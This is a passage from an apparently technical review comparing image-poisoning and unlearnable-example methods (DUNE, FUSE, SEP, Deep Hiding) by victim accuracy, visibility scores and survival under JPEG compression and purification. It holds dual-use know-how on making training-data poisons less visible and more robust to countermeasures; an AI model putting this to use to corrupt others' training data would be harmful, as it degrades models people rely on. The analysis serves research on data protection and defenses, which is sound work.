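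DUNE left a ResNet-18 with 13.26 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.42 percent for SEP in the same test. DUNE shifts colors mainly to help the poison survive countermeasures. Wang and colleagues give no table of visibility scores, so their results don't show how much more visible the shift makes the poison.

In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) do report how visible their noise is, but the noise is error-minimizing. A generator network makes the noise while a surrogate learns from it. Each step deletes a random frequency band from the poisoned image and lowers the surrogate's loss on the true label using what remains, so the noise has to work whichever band is missing.

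FUSE uses SSIM to measure how similar the poisoned image is to the original at low and at high frequencies, and its loss penalizes any difference between the two similarities. Removing this term lowered PSNR from 39.35 to 37.17 decibels and more than doubled LPIPS, from 0.0163 to 0.0374. The ablation results don't include the victim's accuracy, so it's unclear whether the less visible noise was also a less effective poison.

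FUSE loses little strength with a smaller perturbation budget. A ResNet-18 trained on its poisons reached 9.41 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 11.00 percent at 2/255. On CIFAR-100 at 2/255, it reached 1.59 percent, compared with 21.16 percent for SEP, though the training recipes differ.

*Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) uses an invertible network to hide one picture inside another, a method called Deep Hiding, instead of adding either kind of noise. The paper also gives one of the few visibility scores for Fowl and colleagues' poison, 35.86 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 4.1/255 within a budget of 8/255. The next table shows both strength and visibility. Accuracy is a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

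| Poison | Kind of noise | Budget | Clean accuracy | PSNR in decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues' poison | Adversarial | 8/255 | 6.25 untargeted, 7.25 class-targeted | 35.86, on ImageNet images |
| SEP | Adversarial | 2/255 | 14.68 | At least 42.1 |
| DUNE | Adversarial, with a color shift | 8/255 plus the shift | 13.26 | Not reported |
| FUSE | Error-minimizing | 8/255 | 9.41 | 39.35, on CIFAR-10 |
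| Deep Hiding | Neither | 8/255 | 10.28 | 36.25, on ImageNet images |

Readers can't use the PSNR column to rank these poisons, because error-minimizing noise at 8/255 scored 38.71 decibels in Cai and colleagues' test but 34.17 in the Deep Hiding paper. That gap is larger than most differences between methods. The Deep Hiding paper also lists a synthetic poison at 23.59 decibels, which is impossible within a max-norm budget of 8/255, so it can't have compared all the poisons at the same budget.

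The measures also rank poisons differently. Among the six poisons that Cai and colleagues scored, FUSE was best on PSNR and LPIPS but fifth on SSIM. Their scores come from only 100 CIFAR-10 images.

### Fine noise, coarse noise and compression

Well-hidden noise often consists of the same fine detail that JPEG discards, so compression tends to remove it. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which protects photographs from image generators instead of poisoning classifiers, found that at JPEG quality 50 the lowest frequencies kept about 80 to 90 percent of their strength and the highest kept 15 to 20 percent. Its own noise, designed to survive compression, had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.7 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 6/255.

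Coarse noise is harder to hide than fine noise. On a clear sky or a cheek, gradual changes in brightness can show as blotches because there is no detail to cover them. A low-frequency poison could still score well on the usual metrics, even if it looks worse than fine noise. PSNR depends only on the size of the change. SSIM compares small windows, and most windows inside a broad blotch become slightly lighter or darker as a whole, which barely lowers the score. *DCT-Shield* (2025), a protection against AI image editing that works on cosine coefficients, lets users balance surviving purification against staying invisible.

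Some countermeasures also disrupt coarse, low-frequency noise. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) found that resizing mainly changes high frequencies, while a purifier called GridPure significantly changes low ones. *ECLIPSE* (2024), which purifies poisoned images with a diffusion model, classes both Fowl and colleagues' poison and SEP as high-frequency noise, but considers the first fragile and the second robust. JPEG compression still undoes most of SEP's damage.

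Error-minimizing noise works at both high and low frequencies. Cai and colleagues say existing poisons depend mainly on high frequencies, but their own results for this noise don't fit that claim well. When they removed the higher frequencies from the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose only from 16.42 to 23.56 percent. When they removed the lower ones instead, accuracy was 10.46 percent. They didn't run these tests on Fowl and colleagues' poison or SEP.

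Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made a purely low-frequency poison by filling a small block of cosine coefficients with random numbers, once for each class. It needs no surrogate, so it is neither adversarial nor error-minimizing. None of these papers reports a test of Fowl and colleagues' perturbations restricted to low frequencies or crafted under an LPIPS limit, so it is unknown how effective they would remain.

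Wang and colleagues replaced DUNE's color shift with another of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' synthetic patterns, which gives each class a random color in each of 4 or 16 regions. After JPEG compression, a ResNet-18 recovered to about 81 percent accuracy with this pattern, compared with 28.88 percent with DUNE. Adding coarse noise to an adversarial poison is evidently not enough to make it survive compression.

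DUNE may survive JPEG compression partly because it changes the image more than the region pattern does, which also makes people more likely to see the change. The region pattern normally changes brightness values by at most 8 levels. Shifting a whole JPEG block evenly by 8 levels moves its lowest-frequency coefficient by 64, less than the rounding step of 80 for brightness at quality 10. A shift of 25.5 levels, which DUNE's PSNR limit allows, moves it by 204.
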